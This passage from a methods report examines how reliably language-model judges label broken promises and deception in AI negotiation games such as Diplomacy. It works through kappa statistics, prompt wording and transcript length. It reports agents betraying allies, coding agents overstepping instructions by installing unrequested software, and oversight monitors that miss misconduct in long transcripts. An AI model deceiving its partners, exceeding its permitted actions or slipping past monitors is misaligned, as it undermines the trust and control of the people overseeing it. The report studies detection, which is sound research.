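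That summary could help researchers tell these explanations apart, because players are asked to list in it the moves they have agreed to and whether they intend to carry them out. Researchers could compare the stated intention with the order the player submitted before the software replaced it.

| Private summary | Order originally submitted | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to support Germany | Support for Germany with a mistake in it | Failed attempt |
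| Intends to support Germany | A different, valid order | Change of mind |
| Does not mention the promise | A different, valid order | Forgotten or ignored |
| Does not intend to support Germany | A different, valid order | Deliberate break |

A model may write one thing in its summary and do another for reasons it never records, so a stated intention is not proof. An experiment would help more. Duffy and colleagues built a tool that replays a single turn dozens of times under different prompts. They could replay turns in which France had promised support, with and without supports for other powers added to the usual list of orders. If France kept many more of its promises with the longer list, lack of skill must have caused many of the earlier breaks. The AAAI 2026 version of their paper links to the code and game data, so other researchers could also run this experiment.

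### Agreement with itself

To check the tracker, Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o label 50 messages at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely word. The runs agreed on 84% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.5.

These figures imply that the runs would have agreed on 68% of the labels by chance, since (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. If there were two possible labels, as seems likely, about 80% of the messages must have had the same label. Each run in a typical pair would then put about 10 of the 50 messages in the smaller group, but only six messages would be in that group in both runs. That is poor consistency for a model answering the same question twice, even at different temperatures.

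Every label in the check came from GPT-4o, and the AAAI version repeats the check without adding human labels. Duffy and colleagues still treat it as validating their approach, and in their appendix they credit long work on the prompts with achieving "reliable inter-annotator agreement". The check covers messages rather than promises and orders, which suggests that it tested only the first judge. If so, no check of the verdicts that produce the betrayal rate has been published.

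Other research suggests that some of the disagreement came from the higher temperatures. Subasic and colleagues ran several judges, including GPT-4o, five times on 100 items with the same prompt. Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels) was 0.89 near zero temperature and 0.39 at 0.7. Norman and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% at 1. The tracker ran at 0.1, so its published labels are probably more repeatable than the kappa of 0.5 suggests.

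Unstable verdicts tend to cluster on particular items. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same pair. The figure was 4% to 6% for the typical pair but reached 56% for one. The pairs were deliberately close, so a judge's verdicts would probably vary less on an obvious betrayal and about as much on a vague promise.

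Two other studies found that temperature hardly mattered. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), two judges' agreement with human raters barely changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested two Qwen3 models between 0.1 and 0.9, and its measures of inconsistency also stayed almost the same. These results are compatible with the others because both studies used summary scores over many items, which can stay almost the same when individual labels change at random. A betrayal rate is also a summary score, so a high temperature is a greater risk for a researcher who reads individual cases than for one who reports only the rate.

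### The same question in different words

A majority vote over repeated runs evens out random variation but not the effect of the prompt's wording, since every run uses the same words.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separated the effect of changing an instruction's wording from the variation that occurs when the same instruction is repeated. They gave 25 judges 880 items, using two differently worded instructions for each item and repeating each instruction unchanged. In one pair, the first instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the second asked whether it was "accurate", with the same yes-or-no answers. They then subtracted each judge's agreement with itself on the repeated instruction from its agreement across the two wordings.

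| Task | Average loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 percentage points |
| Deciding whether a statement is correct | 5.7 |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 4.5 |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that only the first two losses clearly exceeded their two-point threshold for a meaningful effect. The factual question is the closest to asking whether a player kept a promise. Newer judges did better on it, but rewording still affected them. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 1.6 points and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 3.0, compared with 11.4 for the much older Llama 3 8B.

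Subasic and colleagues found much larger effects. They wrote five versions of each judge prompt and tested them on five models. Average kappa across the versions was 0.40, and GPT-4o's was 0.42. On a yes-or-no question about whether a reply in a conversation was understandable, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.23. When ten people rated items under the same sets of instructions, their kappa was 0.80.

The versions may not have been fully equivalent. Some described the judge's role or the context differently, and human raters scored their equivalence at an average of 76 out of 100. Agreement also looks different depending on how it is measured. Kappa was low on yes-or-no tasks, but the original version matched the most common verdict of the five in 94.7% of cases. This can happen when most items receive the same answer and the versions disagree about the exceptions. High overall agreement is therefore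 not very reassuring in a game with few broken promises, where the exceptions are what the researcher wants to count.

Rewording the judge's instructions can also change which model ranks first. Subasic and colleagues had a judge rank four models under each of five wordings. When the judge graded factual answers, 43% of the models' rank positions changed between wordings, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. The ranking never changed on one set of everyday conversations. Duffy and colleagues report one wording of each prompt. The 16-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi-K2 might well remain if the prompts were reworded, but the gap of about two points between Qwen3 and Mistral-Small might not.

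These experiments tried to change the prompt's wording without changing its meaning. Removing "Let's..." from the list of promises changes the meaning, and there is no reason to expect its effect to be as small as that of replacing "correct" with "accurate". A study of broken promises should therefore report separately how its results vary with the definition of a promise and with the wording of the prompt.

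### Examples and the order of the options

Many researchers add worked examples to a judge's prompt, and Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) found in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* that the balance of those examples can matter. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether answers to questions about videos matched the correct answers. They changed the four examples in the prompt while keeping the answers fixed. Two people also labelled 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another language model settled their disagreements.

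| Examples in the prompt | Accepted, first dataset | Accepted, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| One "yes", three "no" | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two "yes", two "no" (two sets) | 55.0% and 55.5% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| Three "yes", one "no" | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Reference labels | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Mostly positive examples in the prompt made the judge far too lenient, while mostly negative ones made almost no difference. Ahmad and colleagues think the judge already tended to answer "yes", so the positive examples reinforced this tendency and the negative ones only offset it. The evidence for this asymmetry is thin, because only one set of examples was mostly positive, and it also contained a different mix of questions. A test with a single example was consistent with it, however, as prompts with a "yes" example produced scores 5 to 7 points higher than prompts with a "no" example.

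A judge that leans towards answering "yes" could push the betrayal rate up or down, depending on the question. It will count too many promises if asked whether a message contains one. It will miss betrayals if asked whether France kept its promise, and find too many if asked whether France *broke* it. Duffy and colleagues' prompts contain no worked examples, but the first prompt lists only phrases that do count as promises, which might also lead the judge to count too many. Adding some friendly remarks that are not promises would be an easy way to test this.

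The order of the options can also affect the judge's answer. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judges tend to pick scores at certain positions in a list, and that these positions differ between models. When one prompt covered several scoring criteria, their order also changed the scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports similar shifts when the scores were reordered or relabelled, for example with letters instead of numbers. Duffy and colleagues' first prompt requires several labels at once and always lists the types of promise in the same order. Where two types fit equally well, the judge might pick one because of its position. Xu and colleagues found that putting the options in a few different random orders was enough to reduce this kind of error for most models.

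### Diplomacy prompts tested against experts

Unlike these experiments, the one by Li and colleagues used Diplomacy messages. It compared judges' labels for eight negotiation tactics with those of three experts, who also co-wrote the paper. Li and colleagues tried four prompts on the same 128 messages: a basic one, one with examples, one with the full instructions originally written for crowd workers, and one with both instructions and examples.

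The basic prompt did worst. Adding the instructions improved agreement with the experts, and adding examples improved it more, often taking it above 0.61 on Gwet's AC1. Qwen3 8B with both was the best judge overall. Li and colleagues conclude that the prompt matters more than the size of the model, but all three of their judges had about 8 billion parameters, so the experiment could not test the effect of size. It does show that changing only the prompt can raise a small judge's agreement from poor to respectable.

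Agreement with the experts rose even though Li and colleagues' examples were all positive. Ahmad and colleagues' results might be a reason to distrust such examples, but if they had made the judges say "yes" much too often, agreement should have fallen. Li and colleagues also instructed the judge to answer "yes" only when confident, which may have helped. The first prompt in the promise tracker has no such instruction.

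AC1, which Li and colleagues chose because several of the tactics are rare, makes these scores look better than kappa would. It has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no label it is

chance agreement = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the average share of items that the two labellers mark "yes". Take a judge that never flags anything, tested on messages of which 20% are positive. Observed agreement is 0.80 and *p* is 0.10, so chance agreement is 0.18 and AC1 is (0.80 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or about 0.76. Kappa for the same judge is 0. A judge could therefore pass the 0.61 line on a rare tactic without ever finding an example of it.

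This makes some of the highest scores hard to interpret. Agreement was highest on apologies and compliments, which were also among the rarest tactics. Rarity can't fully explain this, because agreement was lower on messages that shared personal thoughts, which were also rare. An apology usually contains the word "sorry", while a personal thought can be worded in almost any way.

The tactic closest to a promise is "game move", which covers any actual or suggested move by the sender or the receiver, including questions about moves. Agreement on it was only middling, even though the judge did not have to decide whether the sender was making a commitment, or to check the sender's later orders.

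## How closely do judges agree with human coders?

Very few published studies have had people and a language-model judge label the same game transcripts for broken promises. Duffy and colleagues compared their judge only with itself. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), players announce their moves in games with fully specified payoffs, so a program can find the broken promises without a judge. The closest test is in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026). Its game is much simpler than Diplomacy, but one of its labels is almost the same as a broken promise.

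### Abandoned agreements in a resource game

Two language models share a pool of resources such as wood, stone and gold, and each has private projects that need a particular mix. In each of a game's four rounds, each model sends up to five messages, and then both submit their purchases at the same time. If together they order more of a resource than the pool holds, both score nothing, so each depends on the other buying what it said it would. The researchers ran 720 games between Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

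Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged each round. Its prompt contained the whole game, including the messages, purchases and rewards. The label "agreement abandonment" applies when an agent publicly commits to taking or avoiding something, then buys something materially different without first publicly revising its plan. The commitment must be specific enough for the partner to rely on, but the partner does not have to accept it. The rubric does not require a motive, but misunderstandings about what a commitment meant get a separate label.

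In one game, an agent proposed taking two stone and eight wood, and its partner agreed. Before buying, the agent recalculated its purchase in its private reasoning, and it then ordered ten wood. The partner had ordered two wood and the pool held only ten, so neither scored. The agent broke its promise, but nothing in its reasoning suggests that it planned to deceive.

Coders still have to use judgement when applying the rubric. The rubric counts "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" as a commitment, but not "I might take wood". Yao, Zou and Hawkins illustrate the label with an agent that said it was leaning toward fibre and then bought mostly silicon. Many coders would call that statement a hint rather than a promise. Coders also have to interpret "materially". Another agent planned to take "around 5 ruby" and bought six, and the paper presents that round as a successful division of resources.

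Late warnings are harder to label. One agent said it would take six stone, and its partner agreed and submitted a purchase based on that. The first agent then announced that it would take ten, and did. The rubric excuses an agent that publicly revises its plan before finalising, and this agent had not yet finalised. The researchers still use the case as an example of an abandoned commitment. Their reading is better because the partner could no longer change its purchase, but a judge following the rubric literally could reach the opposite verdict.

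### What a kappa of 0.63 means here

Yao, Zou and Hawkins tested the judge, Gemini, against human labels for 40 rounds from ten games. Agreement abandonment occurred in 20.0% of the rounds according to the human labels and 22.5% according to Gemini's, with a kappa of 0.63.

The paper doesn't include the full table of agreements and disagreements, but these figures are enough to reconstruct it. The percentages correspond to 8 and 9 of the 40 rounds. Chance agreement is 0.20 × 0.225 + 0.80 × 0.775 = 0.665, so a kappa of 0.63 requires observed agreement of about 0.876. The nearest possible value is 35 rounds out of 40, which leaves five disagreements. The people and the judge must therefore have both labelled the same six rounds positive, since 8 + 9 − 2 × 6 = 5.

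| Reconstructed counts | Humans: abandoned | Humans: not abandoned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Judge does not flag | 2 | 29 | 31 |
| Total | 8 | 32 | 40 |

The judge's precision was therefore 0.67 (6 of 9) and its recall 0.75 (6 of 8). Its total was only one round too high because its two misses offset two of its three false alarms. This would reassure a researcher who wants the overall rate, but a third of the betrayals it flagged were wrong according to the human labels, which matters to anyone who wants to quote individual cases.

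Because the counts are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 0.35 to 0.88 for precision and from 0.41 to 0.93 for recall. They should probably be wider still, because rounds from the same game resemble one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues' program, which had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.71 on Diplomacy messages, could be just as good as this judge or clearly worse.

The test also doesn't measure whether the judge can find promises that agents kept. When neither the human coders nor the judge flags a round, the agents may have kept their promises or made none. Gemini flagged 492 of the 2,880 rounds in the full data (17.1%), but this isn't the percentage of promises that were broken. Calculating a betrayal rate would require a count of all the promises, and nobody has checked whether the judge can count them.

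Another concern is that the judge had access to the result of each round. It flagged 41.7% of the rounds in which the agents ordered too much, compared with 7.4% of those in which they did as well as possible. Some of this difference is expected, because agents who take more than they promised can easily exhaust the pool. But the judge may also have treated a bad result as evidence that somebody broke a promise. Having the judge label the same rounds with the results hidden would help separate the two explanations.

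The game also makes it unusually easy to match promises to actions. A promise to take four silicon and a purchase of nine silicon use the same words and units, whereas Diplomacy messages and orders rarely do. Agreement on Diplomacy promises could therefore easily be lower, unless players write unusually explicit messages.

### Why other labels did worse

Agreement in the same 40 rounds also depends on the label. The figures for rounds flagged by both were reconstructed in the same way as in the table above.

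| Label | Judge | Humans flag | Judge flags | Both flag | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening language | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.79 |
| Appeal to fairness | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 11 | 7 | 0.66 |
| Agreement abandonment | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 9 | 6 | 0.63 |
| Coordination withdrawal | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 8 | 7 | 0.40 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17 | 19 | 15 | 0.70 |
| Voluntary project disclosure | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 27 | 16 | 0.25 |
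| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 29 | 19 | 0.45 |
| Misalignment recovery | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 19 | 4 | 0.12 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 16 | 5 | 0.30 |

Misalignment recovery means that the agents noticed a misunderstanding or a failure and repaired it. To label it, a judge has to recognise the problem, find the correction and decide whether the other agent accepted it. Gemini flagged 19 rounds, and the human labels confirmed only four. Yao, Zou and Hawkins attribute the low kappa to the amount of inference involved. A broken promise is clearer in the transcript because the judge can compare a statement with a purchase.

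Agreement can be poor even when a label requires little inference. "Voluntary project disclosure" means revealing what a private project needs or pays without being asked, and a reader can find that in the messages alone. But the rubric has a long list of exceptions, including planned purchases, vague preferences and information the agent has already given. Gemini flagged 27 rounds, compared with 20 in the human labels, and kappa was only 0.25. A promise rubric that tries to exclude every kind of friendly remark could have the same problem, so its author should test whether the judge applies each exception.

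Agreement on coordination withdrawal, meaning retreat into a safe but less valuable purchase, improved most when the judge changed from Gemini to Claude Opus 4.6. Opus found 15 of the 17 human-labelled cases, while Gemini found 7. But Opus also used a later, specialised rubric, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the instructions. The researchers used Opus's labels for all three behaviours they tested it on. Opus scored higher than Gemini on each of them in these 40 rounds, and if those scores guided the choice, they may be slightly inflated. The researchers tested only Gemini on agreement abandonment, so its kappa of 0.63 does not have this problem.

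The highest kappa in the table, Gemini's 0.79 for threats, is also the most fragile because it depends on only two rounds in which human coders saw a threat. If Gemini had flagged three rounds but included only one of those two, kappa would have been 0.36.

Yao, Zou and Hawkins treat all of these labels as exploratory and base their main results on purchases and scores. That is sensible given this level of agreement. The labels help explain why rounds failed, but a wrong label does not change the count of failed rounds.

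### Very high agreement on Diplomacy messages

Agreement appears much higher in *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of planning and negotiation that includes Diplomacy. Six language models played the seven powers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled 1,864 of their messages on six measures. Members of the research team then labelled a sample themselves. According to the text, they agreed with Claude on 91.67% to 100% of items, but the lowest figure in the table is 91.04%.

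None of the six measures is about broken promises. The closest is proposal acceptance, which counts requests such as "Support me into Munich" and the share that the other player accepts. Accepting such a request creates a promise. But the measure also counts a proposal as accepted if the recipient does not contest it, and silence is not a promise under this report's definition. The worked example includes a matching order as well as a friendly reply, so it is unclear whether acceptance requires the recipient to follow through. If it doesn't, a player who agrees to support an attack and then betrays the attacker still counts as having accepted.

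Another measure records conditional plans such as "If you move to Tyrolia, I'll support you into Vienna". The judge has to find this kind of promise, but doesn't have to decide whether the condition was met or the promise kept.

The sample size is also uncertain. The researchers say they labelled 5% of all messages, which would be about 93, but the percentages fit a sample of 67 items, or 64 for proposal acceptance.

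| Measure | Agreement | Items that fit | Claude's figures for the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message matches the player's stated strategy | 98.51% | 66 of 67 | 98% to 100% match |
| Proposal is accepted | 95.31% | 61 of 64 | 37% to 67% accepted |
| Proposal benefits both sides or mainly one | 97.01% | 65 of 67 | 5.6 to 166 mutual proposals for each one-sided one |
| Message promotes peace, conflict or neither | 100% | 67 of 67 | 0.83 to 9.26 peaceful messages for each hostile one |
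| Message considers the other side's view | 91.04% | 61 of 67 | 21% to 47% do |
| Player makes a conditional plan | 97.01% | 65 of 67 | 3% to 51% do |

Claude judged that at least 98% of each model's messages matched that model's stated strategy (last column). If the team found about the same share, a judge that always answered "match" would also agree with them on about 98% of items. Claude's 98.51% agreement is therefore almost no evidence that it can spot a mismatch. With one disagreement in 67 items, kappa could be 0 if one labeller found one mismatch and the other found none, or 0.66 if one found two mismatches and the other found only one of them.

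Raw agreement is more informative when both answers are common. Across the six models, about 46% of proposals were accepted on average. If the sample was similar, chance agreement was about 50%, and agreement on 61 of 64 proposals gives a kappa of about 0.91. The same calculation gives about 0.81 for the measure of considering the other side's view. The measure with the lowest raw agreement is therefore better evidence of the judge's reliability than the one with 98.51% agreement.

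If that estimate for proposal acceptance is right, it is encouraging evidence that judges can recognise when a player accepts a proposal. It is higher than any estimate for the resource game, perhaps because the judge could usually find the request and the reply within one round of negotiation. Yao, Wang and colleagues do not report how closely members of the team agreed, so we can't tell whether the labels were easy to assign or the team had developed a shared interpretation of them.

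### When almost nothing is positive

Kappa corrects for one label being much more common, but it becomes unstable when the other label is very rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that overstep their instructions, for example by installing software nobody asked for. Three annotators labelled 200 agent runs, and the researchers compared the majority label for each run with the labels from three judges. When labelling whether agents made unnecessary changes to the computing environment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the majority on 98.0% of runs, but its kappa was −0.01.

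If every kappa comes from the same 200 runs, the scores of all three judges are possible only if the human annotators found exactly one violation. The middle columns below are reconstructed from that count.

| Judge | Runs flagged | Violations found (of 1) | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 0 | 98.0% | −0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 0 | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51 | 0 | 74.0% | −0.01 |

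Kappa is the same for a judge with three false alarms and one with 51. Raw agreement differs between them, but it would be highest, at 99.5%, for a judge that never flagged anything. If Claude had flagged the one real violation along with two runs with no violation, its kappa would have been 0.50, so a single run can determine whether a judge looks useless or moderately good.

Do and colleagues attribute the low scores largely to this effect, which statisticians call the prevalence paradox. When nearly every run is innocent, chance agreement is close to 1, so a few disagreements are enough to bring kappa close to zero. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because all three judges missed the only violation, and the low kappa accurately reflects that. The main problem is that one positive case is too few to measure recall with any statistic.

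The results were similar for the other rare violation, wasting computing resources. By the same reconstruction, the annotators found three cases. Claude flagged one run and Gemini flagged ten, all incorrectly. DeepSeek found two of the three cases, but it flagged 105 of the 200 runs. Gemini later served as the benchmark's main judge and reported environment violations in up to 53% of the runs in one setting, a figure that the human check gives little reason to trust.

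The judges differed clearly on a label that applied to more runs, which was whether an agent had read the right files. Gemini had 96.5% raw agreement with the human coders and a kappa of 0.85, while Claude had 85.0% and 0.08. Claude's agreement was therefore barely better than chance, although it might look usable from the raw percentage alone.

Studies of broken promises can run into the same problem if they sample messages at random, because few messages contain a broken promise. Wongkamjan and colleagues' expert check avoided it only by covering 4,792 messages, including 28 positive cases. A random sample of 200 would have contained about one. It therefore helps to check the number of positive cases before looking at kappa, and to be suspicious of papers that report only percentages.

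### Can a judge agree better than people do?

A kappa of 0.63 is poor if two careful people would reach 0.90, and close to the best possible if they would reach only 0.65. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, report both comparisons for a different kind of transcript. Two language models each saw half of a puzzle, such as a maze or a seating plan, and had to solve it by talking. A judge labelled each conversation with a yes or no on four questions:

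- **Grounded:** Could every claim be traced to information that one of the agents had?
- **Queried:** Did either agent ask the other for a specific fact?
- **Integrated:** Did the agents combine what they both knew before deciding?
- **Re-derived:** Did the agent receiving the answer work through it again?

Four experts labelled 100 of these conversations without knowing which models took part, how they scored or what the judge decided. On "grounded", the experts had a kappa of only 0.40 with one another, while the judge had a kappa of 0.71 with their majority vote.

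This does not necessarily mean the judge was better than the experts, because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes and is therefore easier to agree with than a single person. Suppose that yes and no are equally common, that each expert is right about 82% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. Two experts then agree on about 70% of conversations, which gives the observed kappa of 0.40. The majority of four experts, with ties settled by a coin toss, is right about 91% of the time. A fifth expert with the same skill would agree with that majority on about 76% of conversations, for a kappa of 0.52.

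The last column below applies this calculation to all four labels.

| Label | Experts with one another | Judge with the majority | Expected for a fifth expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Queried | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Integrated | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Re-derived | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

With 100 conversations, differences of less than about 0.15 could be chance. The judge seems to have been closer to the experts' shared view than a typical expert was on "grounded", but probably further from it on "re-derived". On the other two labels, it scored slightly higher than the experts did with one another, but no better than an extra expert would be expected to, and perhaps a little worse. For all four labels, a paper that reported only the first two columns would make the judge look better than it was.

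The calculation is rough, because experts tend to make the same mistakes on hard cases. Sun and colleagues also do not explain how they handled conversations on which the experts split two to two. If they dropped those conversations, a fifth expert's expected kappa for "grounded" would rise to about 0.60, still below the judge's score.

The judge may have done well on that label because people differ in how strictly they apply it. To decide whether a conversation is grounded, a coder must check every value in a long exchange. In one street-map puzzle, an agent described walls in the wrong places because it had swapped the rows and columns. Its partner corrected some coordinates but did not question the list of walls. People differ in how many such details they check and how serious an error must be before they count it, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the majority vote smoothed out these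 differences. Checking promises against orders involves similar work, so a judge might have the same advantage there, but their puzzles contained no promises and the agents had no reason to betray each other.

They also chose their sample so that positives would not be rare. Half the conversations had succeeded and half had failed, and every label had examples of both of the judge's answers. This makes kappa more stable, but the scores apply to that mixture. The same judge could have a lower kappa on ordinary conversations where one answer is rare.

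Two related studies compared judges with people at labelling deception. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), people and a judge labelled 48 logs of social interactions step by step, using 23 categories of behaviour. Kappa was 0.79 between human coders and slightly lower, at 0.71, between humans and the judge. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), GPT-5.1 reached 0.82 against the consensus of two annotators on 60 items. Because both studies are about deception, a judge that did as well in either could still mislabel a promise that a player broke by mistake.

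Yao, Zou and Hawkins do not report how many people labelled their 40 rounds or how well those people agreed, so readers cannot tell how many of the judge's five disagreements with the human labels were mistakes. Some may have come from hedged statements such as "leaning toward fiber", which a second person might well have labelled the same way as the judge.

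## Does a longer transcript make the labels worse?

The judge in the resource game read all four rounds before labelling any of them. Going by the token counts in Yao, Zou and Hawkins, a whole game is between about 16,000 and 26,000 tokens, including the agents' private reasoning. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read, and a thousand of them make about 750 English words.) A Diplomacy transcript can be much longer. Duffy and colleagues' benchmark games could last until the game year 1925, or 50 turns with three rounds of negotiation in each. If all seven powers sent one 100-token message per round, the messages alone would fill 105,000 tokens.

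Researchers can give the judge only part of a game, called a window. A short window may leave out evidence, because players can make a promise in one turn and withdraw or break it in a later one. A long window contains the evidence, but the judge may overlook it or assign it to the wrong turn.

### One pact, three windows

In an invented game, Germany holds Munich and Belgium, and France has an army in Burgundy, next to both.

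| Turn | Messages | France's orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | France: "I won't attack you for three turns, starting now." | No attack on Germany |
| 2 | Germany: "From next turn, let's limit that to Munich. Belgium is fair game." France: "Agreed." | No attack on Germany |
| 3 | None | The army in Burgundy attacks |

France breaks its promise if the army attacks Munich but keeps it if the army attacks Belgium. The attack on Belgium is allowed even on the strict view that only the listener can release a speaker from a promise, because Germany, the listener, proposed the change.

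| What the judge sees | Attack on Munich | Attack on Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| Each promise and the next orders only | Kept (**wrong**) | Kept |
| France's first message and the orders for turn 3 | Broken | Broken (**wrong**) |
| The full game | Broken | Kept |

The next-orders judge is right about Belgium only by luck, since its transcript doesn't include the attack. The second judge's transcript includes the attack but not the renegotiation. Giving it France's latest message wouldn't help, because "Agreed" doesn't specify what France agreed to, and the judge would probably record no promise. The full-game judge gets both cases right as long as it finds the exchange in turn 2. If it misses that exchange, it makes the same mistake as the second judge. It also needs a rule that the revised pact replaces the original, or it may count an attack on Munich as two broken promises.

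These mistakes change the measured betrayal rate in opposite directions. Suppose that in the game where players broke 10 of 40 promises, they broke four of the 10 in a later turn than the one in which they made them. A next-orders judge would give a rate of 15% (6 of 40) instead of 25%. A judge given the original promises and all later orders, but no later messages, would give 38% (15 of 40) if players had renegotiated five of the 30 kept promises before acting against the old terms.

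### The windows in published pipelines

The detector from Wongkamjan and colleagues and the tracker from Duffy and colleagues check a message only against the sender's next orders. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues ran ten-round games and compared each public announcement with the action in the same round. Every game in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* has only one round, so there are no other rounds to check. The judge in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) looks for commitments of money in one reply at a time, without the earlier dialogue. Of these judges, only Yao, Zou and Hawkins's receives a whole game of several rounds.

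A same-round window works well when every announcement concerns the current round, but Diplomacy players often make promises that extend beyond it. In one of Duffy and colleagues' case studies, Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded in Fall 1906 that Italy pull back two armies. In return, it offered to send a French army to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone, and it spoke of "peace with a secure Italian boot". Italy complied. Three turns later, in Spring 1908, France used its army in Tuscany to invade. Duffy and colleagues call this a betrayal, but their tracker would have covered only the orders for Fall 1906. Since a French army did end up in Tuscany, it might well have recorded a kept promise. A longer window would have included the invasion, but the judge would still have had to decide how long an offer of peace with no end date lasts.

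A judge can also seem to detect things outside its window. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) took correct runs of a simulated support desk and inserted one fault into each. A judge with 14 billion parameters saw only the request and the final reply. On four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the original runs just as often because the text it saw was identical. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. Similarly, a next-orders judge that labels a promise "broken" is guessing if the player doesn't break it until two turns later.

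Comparing such a judge with human coders won't reveal the problem if the coders see only the same part of the transcript. The coders in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* saw only the dialogue and the relevant policy facts. That was probably enough for their task, but coders checking promises in Diplomacy also need to see the later turns, even if the judge doesn't.

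A longer transcript can make labels more accurate because a short one contains little evidence. In *ObjexMT* (2025), six models had to work out a user's hidden objective from a conversation, and all six were more accurate on longer conversations. However, the longest group started at only 4,000 characters, or about 1,000 tokens, which is less than one turn of the Diplomacy games described above. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) tested a method for locating faulty actions in agent logs. The method was least accurate on logs of up to 11 steps, most accurate on logs of 12 to 37 steps, and less accurate again on longer logs. It adds statistical analysis to a language model's reading, so an ordinary judge might be most accurate at a different length.

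### When the judge has to search

*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reviews early research on long inputs, which found that models used information best when it was near the start or end of a text. This effect is known as "lost in the middle". More recent studies have tested judges on the transcripts of working agents.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave GPT-4o the logs of agent teams that had failed at a task and asked it to name the agent responsible and the step at which that agent made the decisive mistake. On logs from a hand-built system, GPT-4o named the right agent about 55% of the time but the right step only about 4% of the time. Both scores fell as the logs grew from 5 to 130 steps, and on the longest logs it almost never found the right step.

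Part of that fall comes from having more steps to choose from, since a random guess is right one time in ten on a ten-step log and one time in a hundred on a hundred-step log. Length can't be the whole explanation, because on a separate set of logs with at most ten steps, GPT-4o found the right step about 13% of the time, while random guessing would have scored 19%. A better prompt also helped. When *DoVer* (2025) repeated the full-log test with one, GPT-4o's accuracy on steps rose from 6% to 24%.

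Newer models also had trouble. In *CodeTracer* (2026), judges had to find the steps that caused coding agents to fail. GPT-5 had an F-score of 20.7 out of 100 on easy runs and 17.2 on hard ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.7 and 13.2. Both used more than twice as many tokens on the hard runs, but those runs may have been hard for reasons other than length. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 agent traces, some of which exceeded the models' input limits. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified both the type and location of errors with only 11% accuracy.

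Two experiments isolate length and position better, although neither involved judging. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed a reasoning task inside 64,000 tokens of other text. MiMo-v2-Flash scored 96% when the task came at the end and 8% when it was in the middle. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, with the evidence in ten different positions. All three used the evidence less well as the input grew, and the position of the evidence also affected how well they used it. When given only the relevant passages, the two Qwen models recovered nearly all of the lost performance, so their main difficulty had been finding the evidence. Gemma3-12B recovered less.

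Judges that monitor other agents for misconduct show similar weaknesses. According to *Classifier Context Rot*, even recent frontier models miss more misconduct in long transcripts, especially when it occurs in the middle. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found that the effect varies between judges, and that some fall from near-perfect on short sessions to near chance on long ones, a drop that their short-session scores don't predict.

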